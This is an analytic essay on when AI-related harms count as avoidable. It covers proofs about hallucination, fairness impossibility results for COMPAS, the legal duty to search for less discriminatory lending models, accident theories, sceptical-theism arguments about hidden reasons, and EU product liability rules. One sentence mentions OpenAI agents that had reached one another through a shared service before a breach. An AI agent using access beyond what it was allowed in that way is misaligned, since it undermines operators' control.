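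The proof doesn't cover arithmetic, or facts that appear repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why models should invent books and articles, since real titles tend to appear in many places. They mention lawyers who had to pay $5,000 after submitting court cases that a model had made up. If published cases are cited as widely as articles are, that model's developer can't use this theorem as an excuse. Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable, because developers can reduce it with further training that makes the model less calibrated.

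### Correct answers chosen to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a broader claim, that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training. They use a diagonal argument, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor developed to compare infinite sets. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it looks like this:

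| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| "Correct" answers | no | no | yes |

The last row reverses the answers in bold, so every model gets at least one question wrong. Xu and colleagues extend the table to infinite lists of questions and models, including each model at every stage of its training. In a second version of the argument, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

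The theorem shows that for any such list of models, there is a possible set of correct answers on which every model makes some errors. But those "correct" answers depend on the models' outputs. The correct dose of a medicine doesn't depend on a chatbot's output, so the theorem can't show that a model must get it wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but the questions on which a real model must fail may be ones nobody would ever ask.

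Infinitely many errors may still be very rare. If a model answering an infinite list of questions failed only on those numbered with a power of two, it would make infinitely many errors, but only 20 in the first million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) also separates the claim that errors are infinitely many from the claim that they are frequent.

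Xu and colleagues make a stronger case about specific tasks that take too much computation. Listing every string of 50 letters that uses only "a" and "b" means writing more than a quadrillion strings, and no model can do that in a practical amount of time. But the model can avoid saying anything false by replying that the list is too long. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge, such as a database.

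### What a model can do by declining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a correct database, uses a calculator for sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" extends the minimum error rate proved in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" to models that receive prompts and whose training text includes "I don't know". The result still applies to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, where they learn to predict text. A base model can avoid these errors only by giving up calibration, for example by declining to answer more often than people do in its training text. The proof therefore rules out a model that both closely matches its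 training text and never states a falsehood about arbitrary facts, but developers can choose not to require the close match.

Kalai and colleagues blame the survival of hallucinations after later training largely on how people score models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure of an answer then expects 0.6 points for guessing and none for declining. If a wrong answer instead cost 9 points, guessing would be worth

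0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3

and declining would be the better choice. On this account, many false answers are avoidable by test designers and developers. The argument relies on the arithmetic of scoring, though, and a trial that trained similar models under both rules would be better evidence. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which might prefer to blame the tests rather than its own training methods, but their argument also deprives the company of the excuse that hallucination is inevitable.

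A model that declines 100 questions on which it is 60% sure avoids about 40 false answers but also withholds about 60 correct ones. That may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for pub quiz questions.

### Why some error rates cannot be equal

The second proof concerns fairness between groups. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) showed that some imbalance of this kind was unavoidable, given another property that COMPAS approximately had.

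The proof needs four quantities for each group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of people who reoffend.
- The precision, *v*, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- The miss rate, *m*, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low-risk.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program labels high-risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly labels p(1 − m)N of them high-risk. These people are a fraction v of everyone with that label, so the program must label p(1 − m)N / v people high-risk in total. Subtracting the correct labels leaves p(1 − m)N × (1 − v) / v false alarms. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

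false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the last two factors are equal. Any difference in base rates must then appear in the false alarms. Suppose the precision is 80% and the miss rate 20% in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
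| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |

No programmer can remove the gap while keeping the other figures equal, because the three requirements contradict each other. But a court can ask for a different combination. For example, the program could have a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% precision in both groups if it caught 100 of Group A's 500 reoffenders instead of 400. The proof doesn't show whether that would be better, because that depends on values.

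The proof also doesn't determine the size of the gap. A better program, with 95% precision and the same miss rate, would have false-alarm rates of about 4% and 1%, which would reduce the gap from 15 percentage points to about 3. If the program made no false alarms, there would be no gap.

In the COMPAS data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and miss rates were equal across the two groups, the formula would give Black defendants a false-alarm rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual false-alarm rates were 45% and 23%, a ratio of nearly 2. The miss rates also differed, at 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants, so the proof doesn't show that the whole gap was mathematically unavoidable. If police were more likely to catch Black reoffenders, the recorded reoffending rates would also be misleading.

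As with the insulin trial, these rates can't show whether one defendant's wrong label was avoidable, because another program with the same error rates might have labelled him low-risk.

### One working alternative

If one system avoids the harm and does the job with acceptable trade-offs, the harm is avoidable. Failing to find such a system is much weaker evidence that the harm is unavoidable. Suppose that one in every 200 models of a certain type would treat two groups more equally than a lender's current model. If the lender tried 100 models of that type at random, it would have a 61% chance of finding none that did.

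*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure in American discrimination law as of 2024. A rejected applicant first shows that a lender's practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The lender must then show that the practice meets a legitimate business need. If the lender does so, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which would meet the same need with a smaller disparity.

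Some courts in the 1970s asked employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. No employer could literally show this by searching. In 2013 the federal housing department put the burden of proof on the person complaining, partly so that neither side would have to "prove a negative". Black and colleagues would require companies to show that they made a reasonable search for alternatives. Such a search is evidence that the company behaved responsibly, so it bears on the availability claim, but it doesn't prove that no alternative existed.

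Black and colleagues think that a fairer algorithm with the same accuracy nearly always exists. A model that is right about eight people out of ten could be wrong about any of 45 different pairs, and some pairs would burden one group more than others. Developers who look only at accuracy are unlikely to find the fairest of many equally accurate models by chance. Black and colleagues don't promise a large improvement, because an accurate model has few errors to redistribute.

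Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model under an agreement with two advocacy groups. The firm found that the model approved Black applicants less often than white ones, then tried different combinations of the model's inputs and different training settings. According to Relman Colfax (2024), one of the resulting models would "likely have been a viable alternative" with smaller disparities for Black applicants.

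According to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, Upstart rejected the monitor's alternative model on the grounds that it would be unacceptably less accurate. The disagreement was largely about what counts as equal performance. Black and colleagues explain that Upstart's own measure of performance had a margin of uncertainty, and the monitor accepted alternatives that fell within it. That seems reasonable, since Upstart couldn't be confident that its own model was better. But a lender might still lose money on a small real difference that its data are too limited to detect. Upstart offered its own alternative, which the monitor did not validate. The case is good evidence that a better model was available on paper, but weaker evidence of how the monitor's model would have performed in use, because nobody lent money using it.

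A lender may also argue that approving one group more often is mathematically unavoidable. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out when this is true. They score a model by the share it approves of applicants who would repay, minus a weighted share of those who would default. With equal weights, a perfect model scores 1.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 loan applicants, and 500 people in the first and 200 in the second would repay. A perfect model approves only those people, so its approval rates are 50% and 20%. Equalising the rates with the least loss of accuracy means approving another 300 people from the second group who won't repay. That is 23% of the 1,300 applicants who won't repay, and it lowers the score to 0.77. A lender that scores above 0.77 therefore can't equalise its approval rates without losing accuracy. But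 a model with the error rates in the COMPAS-style table above approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 11% of those who wouldn't, which gives it a score of only 0.69, so some way of choosing among these applicants would score at least as high with equal approval rates.

This refutes the lender's argument from arithmetic but doesn't provide a working model, because the calculation uses knowledge of who will repay. Laufer and colleagues give the same caution about their result. They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally hard in general, even with full information about the population. But with that information, a lender could efficiently find a model very close to it. The difficulty of finding the least discriminatory model is therefore a poor defence for a lender whose model is far from it.

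### Whether the alternative works on new data

An alternative that looks better on past data may not be better for new applicants. In an extreme example from Laufer and colleagues, a rule approves everyone in the lender's old records who repaid, as well as every applicant since the model's launch. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless for the next applicant. Complicated models can fit past cases almost as closely while looking less absurd. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by how a court can reasonably expect it to perform in future, which depends partly on its complexity.

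They tested a simple search on two public datasets. One, Adult, concerns which people earn more than $50,000 a year, and the other, German Credit, concerns creditworthiness. For each type of model they trained 10,000 versions, either by resampling the training data or by changing the random seed. They then drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest disparity on a second set of data, and measured it on a third set that had played no part in training or selection. They repeated the draw 2,000 times. The table compares the chosen version with the average of those drawn:

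| Dataset and model | Change in disparity (percentage points) | Change in performance score |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Adult, random forest, resampled | −1.0 | +0.012 |
| Adult, random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +0.013 |
| German Credit, all four searches | −1.4 to +0.2 (none significant) | −0.006 to +0.003 (none significant) |

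On the Adult data, all the reductions in disparity held up on new data. The random forests also performed slightly better, so their extra disparity served no purpose. The logistic regression became fairer but less accurate, so its fairer version would fail a strict test of equal performance. The German dataset is much smaller and had little disparity to begin with, so the lack of a significant result there doesn't show that no fairer model exists.

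*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a formal test for such cases, which checks whether the data are strong enough to reject the hypothesis that no less discriminatory alternative exists. This protects a company from alternatives that look good by chance. But with a small dataset, the test will often fail to reject the hypothesis even when it is false, so passing doesn't prove that a company's disparity was unavoidable.

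Evidence of a better alternative may also emerge only after launch. Suppose a lender picks one of two models that look identical before launch. A year later, the applicants' records suggest that the other would have had a smaller disparity. Someone suing the lender could present the other model as the obvious choice, which is hindsight bias. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging the lender's past conduct on the data it had before launch. They see a case for using all the data to decide which model the lender should use from now on, but leave open whether this would make a lender liable for something it couldn't have foreseen.

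Even a company that searches honestly often discards the fairest model. In the Adult tests, the chosen version turned out to have the smallest disparity of the 100 in only 30% to 73% of trials, depending on the model and method. In the German tests, this happened in under 2% of trials, little better than picking at random. A company's records may therefore show that it considered and rejected a fairer model even though it searched in good faith.

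### Accidents in complex systems

Some writers on safety argue, without offering a mathematical proof, that certain accidents are inevitable. The best known is the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) centres on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow calls a system complex if its parts affect one another in ways that operators can't foresee, and tightly coupled if a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. He argues that a system with both features will sooner or later have a serious accident that starts with several small failures. Adding slack would make the system safer but would remove some of the efficiency that made it worth building.

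Perrow's argument is plausible as a prediction about many years of operation. It doesn't show that any particular accident was unavoidable, because a repaired valve or a clearer warning light might have prevented that one. It also doesn't address the decision to build the system. Perrow thought society should abandon nuclear power, which would have prevented every later accident at a nuclear plant.

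It is hard to say what observation would count against Perrow's theory of normal accidents. The theory predicts an accident "sooner or later", with no deadline, so ten years without one wouldn't count against it. An analyst could also label a system complex and tightly coupled only after it had failed, and then no accident could be a counterexample. To test the theory, researchers would have to classify systems before they fail and predict an accident rate. Suppose they predicted one serious accident in every 1,000 years of a plant's operation, and 100 such plants then ran for 50 years without any. That would be strong evidence against the prediction, because the chance of that result would be under 1% if the prediction were right and accidents were independent.

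Comparisons would also help. Suppose engineers loosened the coupling in half of a group of similar systems. If the accident rate in that half didn't change, Perrow's explanation would look wrong. A lower rate would support his explanation, but it would also show that people can avoid some of these accidents without abandoning the system. OpenAI made a similar change when it removed the shared service through which its agents had reached one another, but one change after one breach is far too little evidence to test the theory.

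### Failures that rest on reasonable beliefs

In *Anatomy of a disaster*, Downer (2010) gives a different reason why some accidents may be unavoidable. Engineers can't test everything, so they rely on theories and models, and some of these will be wrong even though there were good reasons to believe them. He calls the resulting failures epistemic accidents. They do not require a complicated chain of events or a careless mistake, and he expects more of them in highly innovative systems.

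His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988, a large section of the roof tore off a Boeing 737 over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. Engineers had designed the skin so that a crack would open a small flap and release the air safely. Instead, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up. If the engineers had good grounds for trusting the design, they couldn't have been expected to prevent a kind of failure they didn't know about.

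That argument applies better to the designers than to the accident. The NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage. The aircraft had also made nearly 90,000 flights, although Boeing had planned for 75,000. Inspectors could have found the cracks without knowing that the theory was wrong, and the airline could have retired the aircraft at 75,000 flights without finding any cracks. A precaution can work against a danger that nobody has identified, so ignorance of the danger doesn't make the harm unavoidable.

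Downer's claim about a particular accident is easier to test than Perrow's. Letters from engineers who doubted the theory before the accident would count against the claim, as would a routine test, already used at other companies, that would have exposed the error. A thorough search of the records that found neither would support the claim but, as with algorithms, wouldn't prove it.

Downer's general claim is that tests can establish little. Suppose a regulator wants to know that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours. Even with no failures, it would need about three billion hours of testing to be 95% confident, which would take 1,000 aircraft more than 340 years of continuous flying. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer concludes that engineers shouldn't be able to achieve such reliability with the knowledge that tests and models give them, but he accepts that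 jetliners appear to achieve it.

The jetliners' safety record is strong evidence against the view that hidden errors must keep causing disasters, but it doesn't contradict the narrower claim that nobody could have shown in advance how reliable the planes would be. Downer attributes their reliability to manufacturers changing designs slowly and learning from a long history of flights, including the crashes. Developers of a new AI system have no such history, so by his argument they have some excuse for a first failure that competent people had no reason to expect. They have much less excuse if they release the system widely before they have any experience of how it fails, or if the same failure has already happened elsewhere.

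## Whether unseen reasons could justify the harm

A harm that somebody could have avoided may still have been worth permitting. Suppose the family in the triage case proves that an alarm threshold of 40 would have saved the woman, and that the safety lead could have chosen it. The hospital can reply that the higher threshold protected other patients in some way the family doesn't know about. The family has looked for such a reason and found none. Philosophers of religion have closely studied how strongly a failed search like this suggests that no such reason exists, because a well-known argument against the existence of God depends on the answer.

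### Rowe's fawn

In 1979, the philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that suffers terrible burns in a distant forest fire and lies in pain for days before it dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* sets out the argument that he and others built on such cases, roughly as follows:

1. If God exists, God is justified in permitting an evil only if permitting it is necessary to bring about a greater good or prevent a worse evil.
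2. Permitting at least one evil, such as the fawn's suffering, is not necessary for either purpose.
3. So God does not exist.

Suffering is "necessary" for a good here only if even an all-powerful being couldn't secure that good without it. Such a being could secure most goods without any suffering, so those goods don't count.

Most of the dispute is about the second step. Rowe argues that none of the reasons religious thinkers usually give for suffering fits the fawn's case. The fawn did not bring the fire on itself by a free choice, and the pain did not improve its character. He concludes that there is probably no good that would justify the suffering, because we see none. Critics call this a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see.

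Some inferences of this form are sound. A nurse who looks at a hospital bed and sees nobody can conclude that it is empty. Whether Rowe's inference is as good depends on how visible a justifying reason would be.

### Wykstra's condition

Stephen Wykstra proposed a test for such inferences in 1984. Wykstra and Perrine, in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, explain it with a doctor who drops a hypodermic needle on the floor, looks at it carefully and sees no viruses. The doctor can't conclude that the needle is clean, because it would look the same if it were covered in viruses. Under the test, which Wykstra calls CORNEA, not seeing something is strong evidence that it is absent only if it is reasonable to believe that we would probably have seen it if it were there.

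Wykstra argues that Rowe's inference fails this test. A baby can't work out its parents' plans, and God's understanding would exceed ours by at least as much as a parent's exceeds a baby's. So if God had a reason for permitting the fawn's suffering, we should expect not to see that reason. This position is known as sceptical theism, although an atheist can accept the test too.

Rowe answers that the comparison with parents supports him. Loving parents may put a small child through a painful operation for reasons the child can't understand, but they don't disappear while the child is in pain. If God had reasons people couldn't grasp, God would at least comfort them or tell them that such reasons existed. Many people who suffer report neither. Sceptical theists reply that God's silence may itself serve some good we can't see. That is possible, but it protects the theory by adding a second hidden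 reason to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such additions to the extra circles astronomers once added to planetary orbits to keep the Earth at the centre. Such an addition is acceptable only if the theory gives us independent grounds to expect it.

Justin McBrayer objects to the condition itself. Suppose a man holds a lottery ticket, learns that there are a million tickets, and concludes that he will lose. He would have learned the same thing if he were going to win, so his evidence seems to fail the condition, though it is obviously good evidence. The objection relies on the method of nearest possible worlds, in which we change the result of the draw and keep everything else the same.

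Wykstra and Perrine reply that the condition instead concerns probabilities, and requires the evidence to have a probability below one half if the conclusion is false. Suppose the man at first thought it equally likely that his ticket was the only one or one of a million. Among the cases in which he wins, the chance that there were a million tickets is about one in a million. His evidence would be very unlikely if he were going to win, so it meets the condition. Anyone applying the condition to an AI failure should use this version, because its probabilities can be calculated.

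### What an empty search is worth

Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a justifying reason exists, and let *d* be the probability that the search would find the reason if there were one. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a reason exists is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The formula assumes that the searchers never mistake a bad reason for a good one. If 500 of 1,000 harms have a justifying reason, a search that finds 5% of those reasons turns up 25 and misses 475. It finds nothing for 975 harms, and 475 of those (49%) have a reason. A search that finds 90% of the reasons misses only 50, so 50 of the 550 harms for which it finds nothing (9%) have a reason.

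| Probability of a reason before the search | After an empty search that would find 5% of reasons | 50% of reasons | 90% of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 49% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% |

In the first column of results, which covers the needle, looking hardly changes what anyone should think. In the last column, the search makes a large difference, but people who started far apart still disagree afterwards. Someone who trusted the hospital enough to start at 90% would end up undecided.

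A search that would find just over half of all justifying reasons satisfies Wykstra's condition. But if someone begins by thinking it 50% likely that such a reason exists, and the search finds none, the probability that one exists is still about one in three. Satisfying the condition is therefore not enough to justify a firm conclusion that no reason exists. Wykstra and Perrine associate firm belief with a probability of roughly 99%. Reaching that from 50% would take a search that finds about 99% of reasons.

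Even a poor search lowers the probability slightly, from 50% to 49%. Wykstra at first claimed that suffering was no evidence at all for atheism. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, he later called this claim "reckless" and accepted that suffering is some evidence for atheism, though not enough to turn an agnostic into an atheist.

Small shifts might add up if there are many unexplained harms. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer has good reasons for its decisions in general, and outsiders look into 20 harms. If each search independently had a 5% chance of finding a reason where one existed, finding none in all 20 searches would reduce the probability that the developer has good reasons to 26%.

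But the searches may not be independent. Perhaps 5% of developers with good reasons publish all of them and the other 95% publish none. The first empty search then rules out a developer who publishes its reasons, and lowers the probability that the developer had good reasons to 49%. The next 19 change nothing, because they would be empty whether the developer had no good reasons or kept them all secret. Perrine and Wykstra make this point about God. Unexplained suffering is evidence against a God who would explain it, but once we have ruled out that kind of God, more unexplained suffering isn't evidence against a God who wouldn't. Before adding up unexplained failures, investigators should therefore ask whether a single cause, such as a confidentiality policy, could be hiding every reason.

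### Bergmann's doubt about the known goods

Rowe later restated his argument, saying that none of the goods we know of would justify the fawn's suffering, so probably no good at all would. This is an ordinary generalisation from a sample, like concluding that hot peppers never flower in early spring because none in one's garden do.

The reliability of such a generalisation depends on how representative the sample is. Michael Bergmann argues that we have no good reason to think that the goods we know of are representative of all the goods there are, and he says the same about the evils we know of and the connections we know of between goods and evils. He claims only that we can't tell whether our sample is representative, not that it is unrepresentative. We didn't draw it at random, and we don't know how many goods, evils and connections there are in total.

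We might know the good that justifies a harm and still not see that the harm was needed for it. Similarly, a beginner at chess knows that a grandmaster wants to win, but may not see how giving up a bishop helps.

In terms of the formula, Bergmann denies that we can put any figure on *d*. If *d* could be anything from 0% to 100%, then a 50% chance that a justifying reason exists could become anything from 0% to 50% after a search finds none. As with the probability of necessity in the insulin trial, we have only bounds. An empty search can't raise the chance of a justifying reason, but we can't tell how far the chance falls.

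### Whether the doubt would paralyse us

The best-known objection to sceptical theism is that it would make moral decisions impossible. Someone sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and could easily pull her out. If we can't rule out that a great unseen good depends on an evil, this person can't rule out that such a good depends on the child's drowning. A theist seems to be in a worse position, because she believes God has a justifying reason for every evil he permits. She might conclude that she shouldn't save the child, which is plainly wrong.

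Some theists reply that God has commanded them to prevent suffering, so they don't need to calculate the consequences. This reply is weak unless they can know what God has commanded. If God may have unseen reasons to permit a child's death, God may also have unseen reasons to mislead people about what they should do.

David Anderson gives a better reply, using a distinction of Wykstra's. A good may require only that God *permit* the harm, not that the harm happen. A parent who lets a child decide whether to do her homework gives her the chance to become responsible, even if she works hard and gets a good mark. By this argument, if God permits harm to leave people free to act, a rescuer who saves the drowning child doesn't destroy that good. The reply is less helpful for the fawn, which nobody was in a position to save.

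Critics also object more broadly that if we can't judge the overall value of consequences, we can't know what we ought to do, because whether an act is right usually depends partly on its consequences. Daniel Howard-Snyder replies that sceptical theism doesn't create this problem. If a moral theory makes our duties depend on every consequence of what we do, nobody knows their duties anyway, because nobody can foresee every consequence. If a theory makes our duties depend on facts we can find out, unseen goods don't prevent us from knowing our duties.

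The second half of the dilemma matters most for judging an AI developer. The rescuer can see that her action would save a child's life, and she has no reason to think its unseen effects are more likely to be bad than good. So she should act on what she can see, even though someone who knew everything might see a reason to hold back. If unseen reasons can excuse a decision at all, they can excuse only someone who knew them, as God is supposed to, and not a company that was as ignorant of them as everyone else.

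Unseen reasons might still affect whether the *harm* was unnecessary. Suppose the safety lead copied the threshold of 60 from another hospital without considering whether it was suitable, and it later emerges that a threshold of 40 would have caused so many false alarms that three other patients would have died. The woman's death was then avoidable, but the family can't call it unnecessary by comparison with a threshold that would have led to more deaths. The safety lead still had no justification for choosing 60, and it was the better choice of the two only by luck. A review should report whether the choice was justified separately from whether the death was unnecessary.

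Another objection is that the doubt spreads beyond morality. If God may have unseen reasons for anything, then God might have reasons to make a young Earth look old. Sceptical theists reply that we can know things about the world without first ruling out every possible deception. This is more convincing for the age of the Earth, which we have plenty of other evidence about, than for claims based only on supposed revelation, such as the existence of an afterlife. A company has a similar problem if it asks outsiders to assume it had good reasons it can't reveal. Outsiders who accept this should also consider that the company may have reasons to mislead them about what happened, which makes its own statements much weaker evidence.

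### Comparing explanations without a list of reasons

Paul Draper avoids the problem of unseen reasons by comparing how well two hypotheses predict what we observe. He can make this comparison without surveying all possible reasons for a particular evil or showing that none exists.

The idea comes from David Hume. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humean Arguments from Evil against Theism* describes how Hume's character Philo considers whether the universe's creator is perfectly good, perfectly malicious, a mixture of both, or neither. Draper compares theism with a "hypothesis of indifference", under which life on Earth is not the work of any being that wishes us well or ill.

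Draper's evidence is the pattern of pleasure and pain. Pleasure encourages animals to do what helps them survive and reproduce, and pain discourages what doesn't. If nobody designed this for our benefit, we should expect pleasure and pain to play these biological roles whether or not anyone deserves them. If a good God arranged it, we might expect them to serve moral purposes as well, so that kind people would tend to suffer less than cruel ones. He argues that what we see fits the first expectation better.

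Predicting pain better doesn't show that a hypothesis is true, because it may be less plausible to begin with or fit other evidence worse. Sceptical theists also challenge the comparison itself. Peter van Inwagen suggests that, for all we know, a pattern of pain like ours is necessary for having complex creatures in a world with regular laws. If so, theism might predict the pattern just as well. Timothy Perrine argues that a theist should expect God's purposes to be largely hidden, in which case nobody can say what theism predicts about pain. But if theism makes no predictions about how the world would look, beauty and order can't support it any more than suffering can count against it.

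Draper's method helps judge a developer whose reasons are hard to see. Suppose investigators find 12 settings in a triage program where safety conflicted with cost, and the vendor chose the cheaper option every time. If a vendor that weighed safety seriously would choose the cheaper option half the time, independently for each setting, the chance of it doing so all 12 times is 1 in 4,096. An indifferent vendor would choose the cheaper option nearly every time. The pattern is therefore strong evidence of indifference, even if nobody can list every reason that might have justified the choices.

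The vendor could reply that a single hidden factor, such as a hospital contract that ruled out the expensive options, explains all 12 choices. This resembles van Inwagen's reply, but here somebody can check the claim by reading the contract. The pattern also doesn't show that the setting behind one patient's death was unjustified, because an indifferent vendor may sometimes choose the right setting by accident.

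### What carries over to AI developers

The theological argument is difficult because God, if there is one, has unlimited knowledge and can't be questioned. A developer's reasons are much easier to investigate. Only a few things are likely to have favoured a threshold of 60 over 40: fewer false alarms, lower staffing costs, a faster launch or the terms of a contract. The people who chose it can answer questions, and their test results, emails and meeting notes may still exist. Engineers can also run both thresholds on old patient records and count the alarms. The chance of finding a justifying reason, if there was one, can therefore be high.

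Investigators can estimate how often a search finds a good reason when one exists. An auditor could collect 50 past design decisions known to have had good reasons, and ask a second team to find those reasons without being told them. If the team finds 45, the estimated success rate is about 90%, with a 95% range of 78% to 97%. If someone initially thought there was a 50% chance that the threshold had a justifying reason, a search that found none would lower that probability to between 3% and 18%.

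Bergmann's doubt also applies to this estimate. The auditor can only include decisions whose reasons somebody recorded or remembers, and those reasons are easier to find than the rest, so the true rate for unknown reasons is probably lower than 90%. A sensible check is to include decisions made verbally or by staff who have since left.

Rowe's point about silence is much stronger against a company than against God. A company facing a lawsuit would usually gain from revealing a good reason for what it did, so if it offers none after months of questions, the most likely explanation is that it has none. Some good reasons do need to stay secret, such as a security measure that would stop working if attackers knew about it, but a judge or an independent reviewer can examine those in private. A company's silence about mistakes is much weaker evidence that it made none, because it has a motive to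 hide them.

A developer has an easier case to make than God in one respect, because developers and hospitals have limited money, time and staff, limits that an all-powerful being wouldn't have. But those limits justify a harm only if the alternative would have exceeded them or taken money from something more important. A vague statement that resources were limited doesn't show that either was true.

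Long-run effects are harder to examine. A company might argue that its system will save thousands of lives over the next 30 years, and that these lives outweigh the harm it has already done. Often the future benefit is irrelevant, because the company could have avoided the harm without giving it up. Putting a second person back in Uber's test cars would have cost money, but it would not obviously have prevented Uber from developing self-driving cars.

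The long run does matter when the alternative is to delay a system for years or never build it. Nobody can predict everything that would follow from a hospital's decision not to use a triage model. The model might produce data that improve emergency care everywhere, or it might leave a generation of nurses unable to judge for themselves who is most ill. As Bergmann says, failing to think of a long-run benefit is weak evidence that there is none. The same is true of long-run harms. A reviewer can say that no effect people could identify or reasonably predict within, say, five years justified the harm. Claims about the decades after that need their own evidence, and the company that relies on them should have to supply it.

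### Disclosure under the EU Product Liability Directive

In practice, whether anyone finds a reason or a fault depends on who holds the records. A patient's family can't search a vendor's files. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, gives claimants a way to obtain such evidence and helps them when it is still not enough.

The Directive has been in force since December 2024, but as of October 2026 its rules do not yet apply to products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law, and the rules will cover products that reach the market or enter service after that date. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products.

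The new rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not have used these rules against OpenAI, and neither could a business whose order records an AI agent had deleted.

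Claimants have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

Suppose a vendor launches the triage model in 2027, and the woman's family sues. The family must first present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, such as her symptoms, her score of 41 and an expert's opinion that the score was far too low. The court can then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as its tests on patients with torn arteries. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to present the evidence in a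 form people can understand, which is important if the evidence is a million lines of logs. The vendor can request evidence from the family in the same way.

The family may still be unable to prove their case, so the Directive tells courts to presume parts of it in these conditions:

| What the court presumes | Condition |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required |
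| A defect | The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage |
| A causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical reasons, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely |

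The last row is likely to matter for AI. The Directive's introductory text gives an example of such difficulty, in which a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If the court presumed that the low score caused the woman's death, the vendor could respond with hospital records, which might show that no surgical team was free.

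### The defence for undiscoverable defects

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect when the product reached the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it, for instance through software updates. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the manufacturer itself knew. Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances.

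The defence concerns the availability claim, which is that someone could have taken the alternative with what people knew at the time. It doesn't deny that a better design would have prevented the harm. It resembles Downer's argument about engineers who reasonably trust a theory that turns out to be wrong, but the manufacturer has to prove the defence.

Wykstra's condition is a good test of that proof. Suppose the triage model goes wrong for one patient in 5,000, and the vendor tried it on 2,000 patients without seeing a problem. A trial of that size had a 67% chance of missing the defect, so the clean result is poor evidence that the model was safe and no evidence that the defect was undiscoverable. A larger test, or one that concentrated on patients with torn arteries, might have revealed it. The vendor would have to show that the knowledge needed to design such a test did not exist.

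### Presuming something without knowing it

A presumption is a rule for what a court should conclude when the evidence runs out, and it can be a good rule without being a reliable guide to what happened. Suppose that half of the products in disputed cases are defective. Of the vendors whose products are defective, 30% fail to disclose evidence, perhaps because it is damaging. Of the other vendors, 10% also fail to disclose evidence, because they have lost it or want to protect a secret. Out of 1,000 cases, 150 vendors with defective products and 50 with sound ones fail to disclose. This failure is useful evidence, since it raises the probability of a defect from 50% to 75%. But the court will presume a defect in all 200 cases and, unless the vendors rebut the presumption, will be wrong in 50 of them.

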